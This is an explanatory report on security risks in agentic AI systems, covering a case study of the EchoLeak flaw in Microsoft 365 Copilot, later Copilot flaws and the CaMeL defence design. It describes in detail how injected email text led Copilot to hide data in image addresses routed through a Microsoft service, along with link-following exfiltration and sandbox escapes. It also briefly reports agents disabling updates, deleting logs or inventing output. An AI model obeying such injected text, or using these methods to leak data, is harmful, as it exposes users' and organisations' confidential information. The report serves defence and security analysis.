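# Security blind spots in agentic AI systems, and what knowing a system's architecture does to protect them

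## What an AI agent is made of, and why each part can be attacked

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps, with little or no human approval. Besides returning text for a person to read, as a chatbot does, an agent can search a mailbox, open files, run programs and send messages, using accounts and passwords that an organisation has given it. Agents have spread quickly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 62 per cent of organisations were experimenting with them.

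Agents create blind spots for network defenders, which are components, connections, permissions or actions that the defenders do not know of or cannot observe. Ordinary monitoring looks for malicious software, stolen passwords and unusual logins. An agent that an attacker has misled may show none of these, because it runs approved software under its own account and uses permissions that somebody gave it on purpose. The obvious remedy is architectural knowledge, which means knowing which components a system has, how data flows between them, what each may do, and what the system records when it runs. How well that knowledge protects a system and helps explain an incident afterwards depends on how an agent works inside.

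### One request, step by step

An AI assistant in a company's office might read its user's email, search the company's files and send messages. The user might ask it to find the printing supplier's new quote, compare it with last year's contract and send a summary to a colleague in finance.

Supporting software, the ordinary program around the model, first combines the developer's standing instructions, notes from memory (such as that the user likes short summaries), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request into one long text. The model processes this text and produces more text, in this case a line that names the mail-search tool and the words to search for. The supporting software recognises that line as a tool call and runs the search with a credential, here a token that opens the user's mailbox. It adds the emails it finds to the end of the text and runs the model again.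 Further rounds fetch the contract from the file store and send the summary, and the assistant may write a note to memory for next time.

A component is anything in that account that shapes what the agent does: the model, instructions, memory, data sources, tools and add-ons, credentials, and supporting software. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) published joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The agencies describe much the same components and add that some agents can create further agents to handle sub-tasks.

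Many tools come from outside the organisation. In *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, presented an open standard for connecting AI systems to data sources, so that developers no longer need custom code for each connection. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation compares the standard to a USB-C port. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard. The convenience creates a security risk, because an employee can connect a new tool to the office assistant without the security team knowing.

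A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can influence it or take something from it, and each component adds more of these points. Anyone can send the assistant an email. Criminals can publish a tool with a name similar to a legitimate tool's, which the agencies call squatting. They can also steal credentials, which is easier when an organisation never changes its keys or lets several agents share them. Attackers can also use a tool's description, because the supporting software copies it into the text the model reads. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes malicious MCP servers that hide instructions in these descriptions.

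Memory lets an attack take effect long after it is planted. A document that the assistant retrieves today can leave a false note that steers an unrelated task weeks later, with nothing odd to see at either moment. Chu cites MINJA, a published attack that planted such notes through ordinary queries alone and succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. Chu also argues that a control in one part of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another. The proof assumes that the parts have cleanly separate trust boundaries (the lines between parts of a system that people trust to different degrees), but the boundaries in real agents are less clean. Even so, a filter on the office assistant's incoming mail today does nothing about a note that went into its memory last month.

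### Instructions and data in the same text

Suppose the email with the supplier's quote ends with a line of white text on a white background, telling the assistant to forward the contract to an outside address before writing the summary. This is prompt injection, where someone places text in content an agent reads and the model follows it as if it were an instruction. The email is an untrusted input, meaning content that someone outside the organisation can write.

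The name recalls SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and a badly written site runs them. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that the comparison is misleading. Programmers solved SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the supplier's email. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions from the right place, or mark outside content with special labels. David C accepts that these measures make attacks harder, but he does not expect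 them to end the problem, because the underlying technology does not distinguish instructions from other text. Filters for known phrases are less effective, since an attacker can always find another wording.

Dziemian and colleagues measured how often injections work in a three-week public competition, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. Participants controlled one piece of outside content and had to make the model carry out a particular harmful action. In most scenarios, they also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the model's final answer. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 per cent of attempts. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

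In one of the scenarios, which could have happened to the office assistant, a user asks for the urgent emails, and among them is a fake marketing message with a hidden instruction. The agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of a tidy summary that gives the user no reason to look further.

Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn, because participants saw the preceding conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. The rates do not measure how often such attacks happen in the world. Even at a rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, an attacker who could make 200 independent attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success.

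The models in that competition are no longer the newest, and more recent ones may do much better. Gray Swan, the company that ran it, has held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, an archive of his notes, the programmer Simon Willison discusses a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs in July 2026, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three newer Claude models running in the automatic mode of Anthropic's coding agent. Willison wants independent confirmation, and doubts that the mode could catch an attack in which a software package's setup instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts are also compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 0.4 per cent, and attackers can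 try methods that the testers did not.

### From a bad answer to a bad action

The hidden line in the supplier's email might make a chatbot produce a strange summary, but it can make the office assistant send the contract away, because the assistant has the authority to do so. An agent's authority is what it can do with the permissions and credentials it holds. David C therefore advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call.

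Least privilege is the old security principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. The Five Eyes agencies give two examples of agents that violate it: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Applying the principle requires knowing what access an agent has, and a list of its tools is not enough to establish that. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the NCSC, in interim advice from August 2026, told organisations to include keys, logged-in sessions and OAuth grants (permissions for an application to act in a user's name) when assessing the damage an agent could do.

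Excess authority leads to a failure known as the confused deputy, in which a component with high privileges carries out a request for someone who lacks the privileges to do it directly. The agencies give the example of a company that puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and messages to vendors. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow that nobody had thought risky, gains all of the agent's privileges through it, and uses them to change contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alerts and look legitimate in the audit log because the trusted agent performed them under its own identity.

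In conventional software, engineers can fix a confused deputy by making the program check on whose behalf it acts. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no check inside the model can reliably identify where a request came from. The problem also arises in the software that connects models to other services, and the security notes for the Model Context Protocol list it among the attacks on servers that pass requests on to those services.

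David C recommends a rule from a public discussion between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the office assistant could read the supplier's email, but while that email was in its context it could not open the contract or write to finance, since a supplier may do neither. The user's request would fail, which is a real drawback and shows a limit of least privilege. An assistant can have only the permissions its job requires and still be able to leak a contract, because its job is to read outside mail, look things up in private files and send messages.

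### Counting the paths by which data can leave

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can steal data through an agent if the agent reads untrusted input, has access to private data, and can send data out of the system, for example by sending a message or loading a web address. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft. The three capabilities can come from separate tools, which is why Willison worries about users who mix MCP tools from different sources, but a single tool can also have all three. For example, an MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public comments that anyone may write, open private code, and publish changes that exposed the private code.

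Anyone who knows an agent's architecture can use the test to count the possible paths for data theft. Suppose the office assistant has two untrusted inputs, incoming email and a shared folder where suppliers upload documents. It has three private stores: the mailbox, the company's files and the assistant's own memory. It has two outward channels, email and a chat that includes outside guests. A theft requires one of each, so there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 possible paths.

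Now somebody adds a web tool. The tool is a third input, because a web page is text that a stranger can write. It is also a third channel, because loading a page sends its address to the stranger's server, and the address can carry data. The number of paths more than doubles, from 12 to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27.

The number is a count of the paths to check, not a measure of how likely an attack is, since one path may be trivial to exploit and another nearly useless to an attacker. The count is accurate only if text from every input can be combined with data from every store. Designers can lower it. Keeping web pages away from the company's files removes three of the 27 paths, and closing every outward channel removes all of them.

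Willison thinks closing the channel is usually the easiest of these moves. He welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026 and limits the outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker. OpenAI states that the mode does not keep injections out of the content ChatGPT processes, so a hidden instruction can still distort an answer.

A count is reliable only if the list of channels behind it is complete. Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude chat assistant so that an attacker could not make it visit an address containing stolen text, but the tool could still follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison recounts how Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice asking AI assistants to find their user's profile by following the links letter by letter. The sequence of visits spelled out the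 user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links. The channel in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork was even harder to notice. The agent could email its own user without approval, and when the user opened the message, images in it loaded from outside servers and could send data to them. An attack through EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, began with just an incoming email.

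The test covers theft and nothing else. The hidden instruction that buried the contract deadline needed no outward channel at all.

### Five categories of risk

The Five Eyes agencies describe a broader set of risks, in five categories. Privilege risks come from too much access, as in the procurement case. The agencies illustrate design and configuration risks with a customer support agent whose software checks permissions once, at startup, and keeps using the stored answer after an attacker has taken over one of its components. Behaviour risks include an agent pursuing its goal in a way nobody intended. For example, an agent told to keep a server running might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

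Structural risks come from the connections between components. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw causes several agents to pass vague tasks back and forth until the system is under strain. One agent then invents an output, others accept it as true, and in the confusion an agent picks up a malicious tool. Accountability risks come from the difficulty of tracing an error afterwards. If several agents jointly approve a wrong payment and each has only a partial log, it may be impossible to tell which component or design choice was responsible.

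The five categories overlap, so they are most useful as five ways of looking at the same system. The procurement case is about privilege, but its misleading audit log is also an accountability problem. The agencies list under behaviour an update agent that deletes firewall logs because an insider slipped the request into an instruction to install a patch. That is also a privilege problem, because the agent could delete the logs only because it had write access to nearly everything.

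The agencies therefore advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still included this advice after a revision in September 2026. Taken literally, the advice rules out the office assistant, since few mailboxes are free of sensitive material. The agencies know that organisations already use agents for riskier work. Their guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and the NCSC's August advice includes measures for higher-risk deployments, such as isolated environments and network connections closed by default. Organisations that go beyond low-risk tasks therefore need to know their systems well enough to contain them.

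### Four layers of knowledge about a system

Knowledge of a system's architecture has four layers: components, data flows, authority and the runtime record. Each layer is useful for answering different questions, and those questions change once something has gone wrong.

| Layer | Before an incident | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| Components | What is in the system, and who supplies each part? | Which part was faulty or compromised, and where else is it in use? |
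| Data flows | Can outside text meet private data and an outward channel? | How did the attacker's text get in, and where could data have gone? |
| Authority | What is the worst the agent could do with its credentials? | What could the attacker have reached, and which keys must the organisation revoke? |
| Runtime record | Which actions will leave evidence, and who will see it in time? | What did the agent actually do, and in what order? |

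An organisation can have one of these layers without the others. A bill of materials, which is a machine-readable list of a system's components and their dependencies, can include the office assistant's web tool without showing that the tool can send data out. A data flow diagram can show a link to the file store without showing whether the credential behind it opens one folder or all of them. Components, data flows and authority together describe what could happen, and only the runtime record can show what actually happened. The core of that record is the trace, which lists an agent's inputs, model outputs, tool calls and results in time order. The Five Eyes agencies concede that a complete trace is hard to keep and hard to read.

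The audit log is also not enough on its own. In the procurement case, an investigator with only the log would learn that the procurement agent had approved a payment, which is its job. To suspect the minor tool, the investigator would have to know that the tool was part of the system, that its output reached the agent, and that the agent had permission to approve payments.

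## A data leak through an email assistant: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Outlook, Word, Teams and other Microsoft office programs. It let an outsider steal a company's confidential data by sending one of its employees an email. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. Itay Ravia, who now leads that team, describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025).

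"Zero-click" means the victim does not have to open the email, click a link or approve anything, though they still have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email. Copilot was barely an agent at the time, since it mostly answered questions and could not send email on its own. The data leaked through the way the program displayed its answers, which few people would think of as a tool.

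### From report to disclosure

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried a first fix in April but found further problems in May, according to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025). Microsoft deployed the final fix on its own servers in May, according to the timeline in the academic case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Microsoft and Aim both disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, told Goldman that five months was very long for such a flaw, and attributed part of the delay to the time it took to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

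The flaw is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). Both assessments, recorded in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rate the attack as easy to carry out without an account and the loss of confidentiality as serious. Microsoft also counted a small risk to data integrity and judged that the damage reached beyond the vulnerable component's own area of authority. That second judgement fits the attack well, because text in an email reached files that its sender had no right to open.

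Microsoft's advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), states that nobody had exploited the flaw, that Microsoft had fully mitigated it and that customers did not need to act. The US cyber security agency CISA also recorded no exploitation, and Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that there was no evidence of attacks on customers. Outsiders would have trouble confirming the absence of attacks, because the last part of the data's route ran through Microsoft's servers.

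### The route of the data

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches for material relevant to a question and adds it to the text the model reads. For Copilot, that material includes the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. The data flow in an EchoLeak attack was:

outside sender → mailbox → retrieval → model, which also receives internal files → answer → browser → Microsoft Teams service → attacker's server

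This route crosses one trust boundary when the email enters the mailbox, a second when retrieval places the email beside internal files, and a third when a Microsoft service contacts the attacker's server.

The email contained only text, worded like an ordinary message to an employee. It could sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a related subject. Microsoft tried to block prompt injections with a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, but the classifier missed this one. The model then received the employee's question, the company's files and the stranger's instructions together.

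Following those instructions, the model picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted input makes a model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is a form of the confused deputy problem, because the sender could not read the files but got Copilot to use its own access to them. The sender also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee could not tell from the answer where the instructions had come from.

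Browsers load images automatically, so the image could send data out. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed some forms of link. The other was a content security policy, a list of sites from which the browser may load images. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service was, and that service would fetch an outside address on request. The browser contacted Microsoft's service, which passed the data to the attacker. The employee saw, at most, something like a broken image.

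### What conventional security tools would have seen

The table below lists what would have been visible to a customer's security tools. These entries are inferred from the route the attack took, because neither Ravia nor Reddy and Gujral provide logs from such tools.

| Step | Mail filter | Access control | Data-loss tool | Network log | Why it could look legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Plain text with no malware | An outsider sending mail, as anyone may | An incoming message with no company data in it | An ordinary mail delivery | Companies receive mail from strangers all day |
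| Retrieval combines the email with internal files | Nothing, since its work ends at delivery | Copilot reading items the employee may read | Files staying within Microsoft's cloud | The employee's normal session with Copilot | Searching mail and files is Copilot's job |
| The model writes data into an address | Nothing | No new access to check | An answer going to an employee who may see the data | The same session | Answers often quote internal files and contain links |
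| The interface loads the image | Nothing | No file permission to check | Perhaps company data in a web address, if the tool inspects addresses | An encrypted request to a Microsoft service | Office programs load images from Microsoft constantly |

Access control worked as intended. The employee was entitled to read the email and the files, and Copilot used the employee's permissions. Tighter permissions would have reduced what an attacker could steal but would not have stopped the attack. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* describes how old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups often let employees read more than their companies intend. An assistant can find such material much faster than a person browsing folders.

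The data-loss tool was most likely to catch the leak at the last step, when confidential text left inside a web address. But Reddy and Gujral think that monitoring outgoing traffic for personal data and suspicious addresses would have failed. Brad LaPorte, marketing chief at the security vendor Morphisec, claims more broadly in SecurityInfoWatch that data-loss tools work poorly when agents use legitimate channels, and that network tools cannot inspect encrypted AI traffic. His company sells a competing product, and his claim about encryption is too sweeping. Some companies decrypt their employees' web traffic and could have read the whole address, including the stolen data. Their logs would still have shown Microsoft as the destination, because Microsoft's request to the attacker happened outside the customer's network.

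An investigator would face a similar problem afterwards. The customer's logs might show that an email arrived in March, an employee asked Copilot a question in April and the browser then loaded an image. To connect these events, the investigator would need a record that Copilot retrieved the email to answer the question. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping logs of prompts, sources and outgoing requests for this purpose.

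### Where one rule would have broken the chain

Such a rule could have applied at the boundary between the email and the internal files. Reddy and Gujral argue that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses email from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects. Because this rule, like the one David C recommends, would also block some legitimate requests, they would allow outside material when the user explicitly asks for it. With this exception, an employee who asked for a comparison with a malicious email would still be exposed unless the system also separated instructions from data.

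Restricting where data could be sent would have disrupted users' work less. Microsoft could have let the browser load images only from a short list of sites, none of which would forward a request to an outside address. It could also have made the Teams service reject any address without a valid signature from Microsoft's own software. Either rule would have stopped the automatic leak, and few employees would have noticed the difference. But the model would still have followed the instructions in the attacker's email, so the attacker could have distorted an answer or tried to make the employee click a link.

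Reddy and Gujral rate eight defences against the steps of the attack. They give four a passing mark for stopping the automatic leak: lists of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, signed requests for images, and human approval when outside content is involved. They give a failing mark to restricting Copilot to internal sources by default, which conflicts with the claim that the attack would fail by design. The ratings are best read as informed opinion because, although Reddy and Gujral refer to tests at one point, they state that they ran no experiments and worked only from public information.

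### Whether a data flow map would have revealed the flaw

Even a rough map of Copilot would have shown that it combined untrusted email, private files and a way to send data out, the three parts of Willison's test. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short comment that borrows Ravia's title, Willison (2025) wrote that similar attacks had already appeared in a dozen products. Microsoft evidently knew of the danger, because it had placed a classifier, a link filter and a content security policy in the attack's path. Gruss told Goldman that the company had tried to block such attacks at several points.

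Microsoft overlooked the fact that a service on its list of permitted sites would forward requests to any address. The list in Ravia's report has 29 different entries, 11 of which cover whole families of sites. A map with the note "images load only from approved sites" would have made the exit look closed. To find the opening, somebody had to check what each service behind those entries could do. Ravia's team did this and found two usable services. One belonged to SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, and worked only if the victim accepted an invitation. The other, a Teams service, required no action from the victim.

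A flow map would therefore have revealed the flaw only if it recorded what each component could do for a stranger, as well as which components were connected. Microsoft had built all the relevant parts and could have made such a map. The months it spent bringing the right teams together suggest that no single team understood the whole system, although Gruss's account is the only public evidence for this. Keeping the design private may have slowed Aim's researchers, but they still reverse engineered Copilot from outside in about three months.

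Customers could see much less of the system than Microsoft could. An administrator could know which employees had Copilot and which files they could open, and that strangers could email them. Anyone could read the content security policy by inspecting the web page, but customers could not change it. Customers could not examine the classifier or the retrieval system, and even Ravia's team did not know exactly how the retrieval worked.

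Ravia writes that, to the best of his team's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. Gruss told Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk, which leaves open whether another configuration was safer. Aim sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial interest in customers feeling exposed. But Microsoft made the fix entirely on its own servers, which supports the view that customers could do little short of keeping Copilot away from mailboxes that received outside mail. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft later added options to limit Copilot's use of outside communications, which would give customers some control over the most important boundary, the one between outside messages and Copilot.

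Customers could not confirm the fix from their own software inventories. The public record lists Copilot as a service that exists only on the vendor's servers, and it gives no version number for the flawed product. A company's inventory would have shown the same entry, "Microsoft 365 Copilot", before and after the fix.

### Similar flaws in 2026

Researchers found several similar flaws in Microsoft's assistants during 2026. These findings do not show that Microsoft's products are less secure than others, since a widely used assistant attracts more research. The link-following flaw in Anthropic's Claude also let data out through a web request that looked harmless.

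In June, the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a way to steal emails, meeting details and login codes through Copilot's enterprise search (Taler, *SearchLeak*, 2026). The victim had to click one link, which led to a genuine Microsoft address, so ordinary filters were unlikely to flag it (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). Microsoft rated this flaw critical as well, but gave it a numerical score of only 6.5.

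Varonis followed in August with CoSnitch, a flaw that mainly affected the consumer version of Copilot. According to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft Copilot, il bug CoSnitch svelato dall’assistente stesso*, the researchers learned about an undocumented feature by repeatedly questioning Copilot. An attacker could then have Copilot search connected services such as Gmail. The requests came from an authorised account, so those services had no reason to block them. Microsoft fixed the flaw on 18 August, and Varonis found no sign of real attacks.

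The closest successor to EchoLeak came from the same research group, now part of Cato. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, reported three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. All began with a malicious email that Microsoft's classifier failed to stop, but they sent data out by different routes, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes. In one, Copilot put data into an image address and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, forwarded it. Bing was already on the list of permitted image sites in 2025, although that does not prove the same route was open then. In another, Copilot created a document containing the address, and Microsoft's background software visited it. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that this could happen after the conversation had ended, when an employee would have no reason to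 be watching.

The remaining ReLeak attack used the sandbox, an isolated environment where Copilot runs code. According to Microsoft's documentation, the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic, but the researchers were able to send data out of it. A customer who had carefully mapped data flows from that documentation would have marked this route as blocked. Microsoft patched the three flaws between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

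A separate attack, ChatMate, exploited a similar gap between the design and the running system. The security company Rubrik reported the underlying flaw to Microsoft in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April. According to a reposted press account, HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, the sandbox had no internet connection, but the machine it ran on did. An attacker could use a document with hidden instructions to escape the sandbox and then question the victim's Copilot directly, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the document.

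## Using a known architecture to block prompt injection: CaMeL

Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email, which read like an ordinary message to an employee. CaMeL, a design for AI agents, does not depend on recognising such text. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. They assume that malicious instructions will reach the agent, and arrange its parts so that those instructions cannot determine what it does. To build such an agent, developers must know which tools it has, what each tool returns and where data may go.

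Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, wrote that in two and a half years he had seen "alarmingly little progress" on prompt injection until the CaMeL paper. CaMeL builds on one of his own ideas, so he is not a neutral judge.

### Two models, an interpreter and a set of policies

That idea comes from *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). The pattern uses two language models. A privileged model chooses the actions but never receives outside content, while a quarantined model processes that content but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains how CaMeL implements the pattern in a working system.

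The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. It does this before the system opens any email or file, so neither can add a step to the plan.

Some steps need information, such as a date or a name, from untrusted text. For these, the program calls the quarantined model, which reads the text and returns a value in a fixed format. If the text contains an instruction to forward a contract, the quarantined model has no means of carrying it out, but it can still return a false value.

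An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It tracks data flow by labeling every value with its source and who may read it, and by carrying those labels over to any new value computed from it. Different parts of one item can have different labels. For example, the description of a calendar event may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

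Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the tool, its inputs and their labels, then allows or denies the call. One policy lets the agent change a password only if the new password came from a trusted source, such as the user.

The two models and the labels protect against different things. Separating the models ensures that only the user's request and other trusted information determine which tool calls are possible and in what order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the plan the program takes, but it cannot add one. The labels and policies are necessary because a false value can do harm even when the plan is good.

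### An altered address in Bob's note

Suppose the user of the office assistant types: "Send the report to the address in Bob's note." The note is in the folder that suppliers can write to. An attacker has replaced Bob's address with a similar one and added a line telling the assistant to send last year's contract too. The planner, which has seen only the user's sentence, writes:

```
note    = read_file("Bob's note")
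address = quarantined_model("Find the email address in this text", note)
report  = read_file("Quarterly report")
send_email(to = address, attachment = report)
```

As the program runs, the interpreter labels the values:

| Value | Where it came from | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `note` | A folder that outsiders can write to | No | Staff and suppliers |
| `address` | The quarantined model's reading of `note` | No, because `note` is untrusted | Staff and suppliers |
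| `report` | The company's own files | Yes | The user and the finance team |

The added line about the contract has no effect, since the program contains no step that opens the contract. The altered address gets further, because an address is exactly what the program is looking for. By the last line, `address` holds the attacker's address, and the interpreter applies the policy for sending email. A simple version would be:

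```
before send_email(to, attachment):
    if the user supplied "to":                       allow
    if "to" is a permitted reader of "attachment":   allow
    otherwise:                                       stop and ask the user
```

The user did not type the address, and its owner is not a permitted reader of the report, so the email does not go out. CaMeL can block the action or ask the user to confirm it, according to TechSpot. The question might read: "Send 'Quarterly report' to bob@suppl1er.example? This address comes from a file that people outside the company can edit."

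CaMeL would require the same confirmation for Bob's real address, because that would come from the same untrusted note, so the request doesn't mean CaMeL has detected an attack. The user has to spot the wrong character, and someone who has approved twenty such requests this month may well approve this one. Even so, the attacker is limited to supplying one wrong address, rather than using everything the assistant can do, and the user sees that address before the email is sent.

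Nikolaou and colleagues use a similar plan, in which an agent takes Bob's address from messages in a chat channel and writes to him. Their extension of CaMeL, CaMeLoT, checks the whole plan against the policies before running any of it. It rejects this plan and reports which sequence of steps broke the policy, so that the planner can try another. In the office, a second plan might get Bob's address from the company directory, which outsiders cannot edit.

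### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark two of whose designers also worked on CaMeL. It contains 97 tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. In the bank, for instance, a user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. Pairing users' tasks with attackers' goals gives 629 security cases. Success is measured by inspecting the simulated mailbox or bank account rather than by asking a language model, because an injection might fool that model too.

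*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that the original CaMeL evaluation recorded two successful injections. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a document, a case that CaMeL's designers place outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, which was enough to trigger the benchmark's text-matching test. Peters-Gill and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original CaMeL paper, describe the reduction in completed tasks under CaMeL as comparatively modest.

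Other teams have since measured a larger drawback. *SecureClaw* (2026) presents a competing defence and reports results for CaMeL's released code, adapted for the same test. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Garby and colleagues used only the bank's 16 tasks, but ran each three times with two models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5, both with and without CaMeL's policies.

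| Test | Tasks solved with no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw, all four settings | 29 of 97 | 0 of 629 |
| Nikolaou and colleagues, all four settings | 49 of 97 | Not tested |
| Garby and colleagues, bank, policies off | 32 and 34 of 48 | 5 of 622 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, bank, policies on | 18 and 18 of 48 | 0 of 588 completed runs |

For comparison, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 without CaMeL solved about 89 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks when it was not under attack. The model differs from those in the table, so the gap does not isolate CaMeL's effect. The adapted code may also have lowered the score in SecureClaw's run, where the competing defence solved 59 tasks and let four attacks through.

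In about two thirds of the pairings of task and attack in the banking runs, the attacker needs a tool that the user's task would never call, so separating the two models is generally enough to block the attack. The policies stopped the few attacks that remained, but they also cut the share of tasks solved from about 69 per cent to 37.5 per cent. These figures are rough because they rest on 16 tasks and many of the attacked runs never finished.

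Nikolaou and colleagues give a clearer idea of why tasks fail. In 22 of the 97, the planner wrote a program that did not do what the user wanted, which a stronger model might fix. In at least 17 more, the policies blocked the program even though there was no attack. A better planner would help less with these, because some requests require data to move in a way that the policy forbids. Garby and colleagues mention a proposal to let the user confirm such steps. This would allow some of the blocked tasks to finish, but the user would have to answer more questions like the one about Bob's address.

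CaMeL may be less worthwhile with newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues rebuilt AgentDojo for teams of agents and attacked each model 949 times without CaMeL. The attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Giving each agent CaMeL cut the average over five models from 12.9 to 0.2 per cent, and nearly all of that drop came from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the two strongest models' task success rate by 13.4 percentage points. A company that went by these numbers alone might leave CaMeL out. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 doesn't show it is immune, since the benchmark's attacks may be too weak to fool it.

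CaMeL also uses more tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that it used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o.

### Detection compared with design

A filter is much easier to install than CaMeL because it only removes or reports incoming text that resembles an injection, and the agent otherwise works as before. Filters can also do well in tests. When Debenedetti and colleagues added an attack detector in 2024, the success rate of their attacks fell to 8 per cent, from just under 25 per cent against the best agents of the time. *Indirect Prompt Injections* claims that a filter that cleans up tool results provides security similar to or better than CaMeL's, with about a fifth of the input tokens.

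Attackers can study a filter and reword their text until it passes. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops one attack and fails against the next. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, bypass defences against prompt injection. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 winning attacks from their competition, all of which work against the open model Qwen and none of which work against the closed models. A defence that stops all 95 might still fail against an attack written specifically for it.

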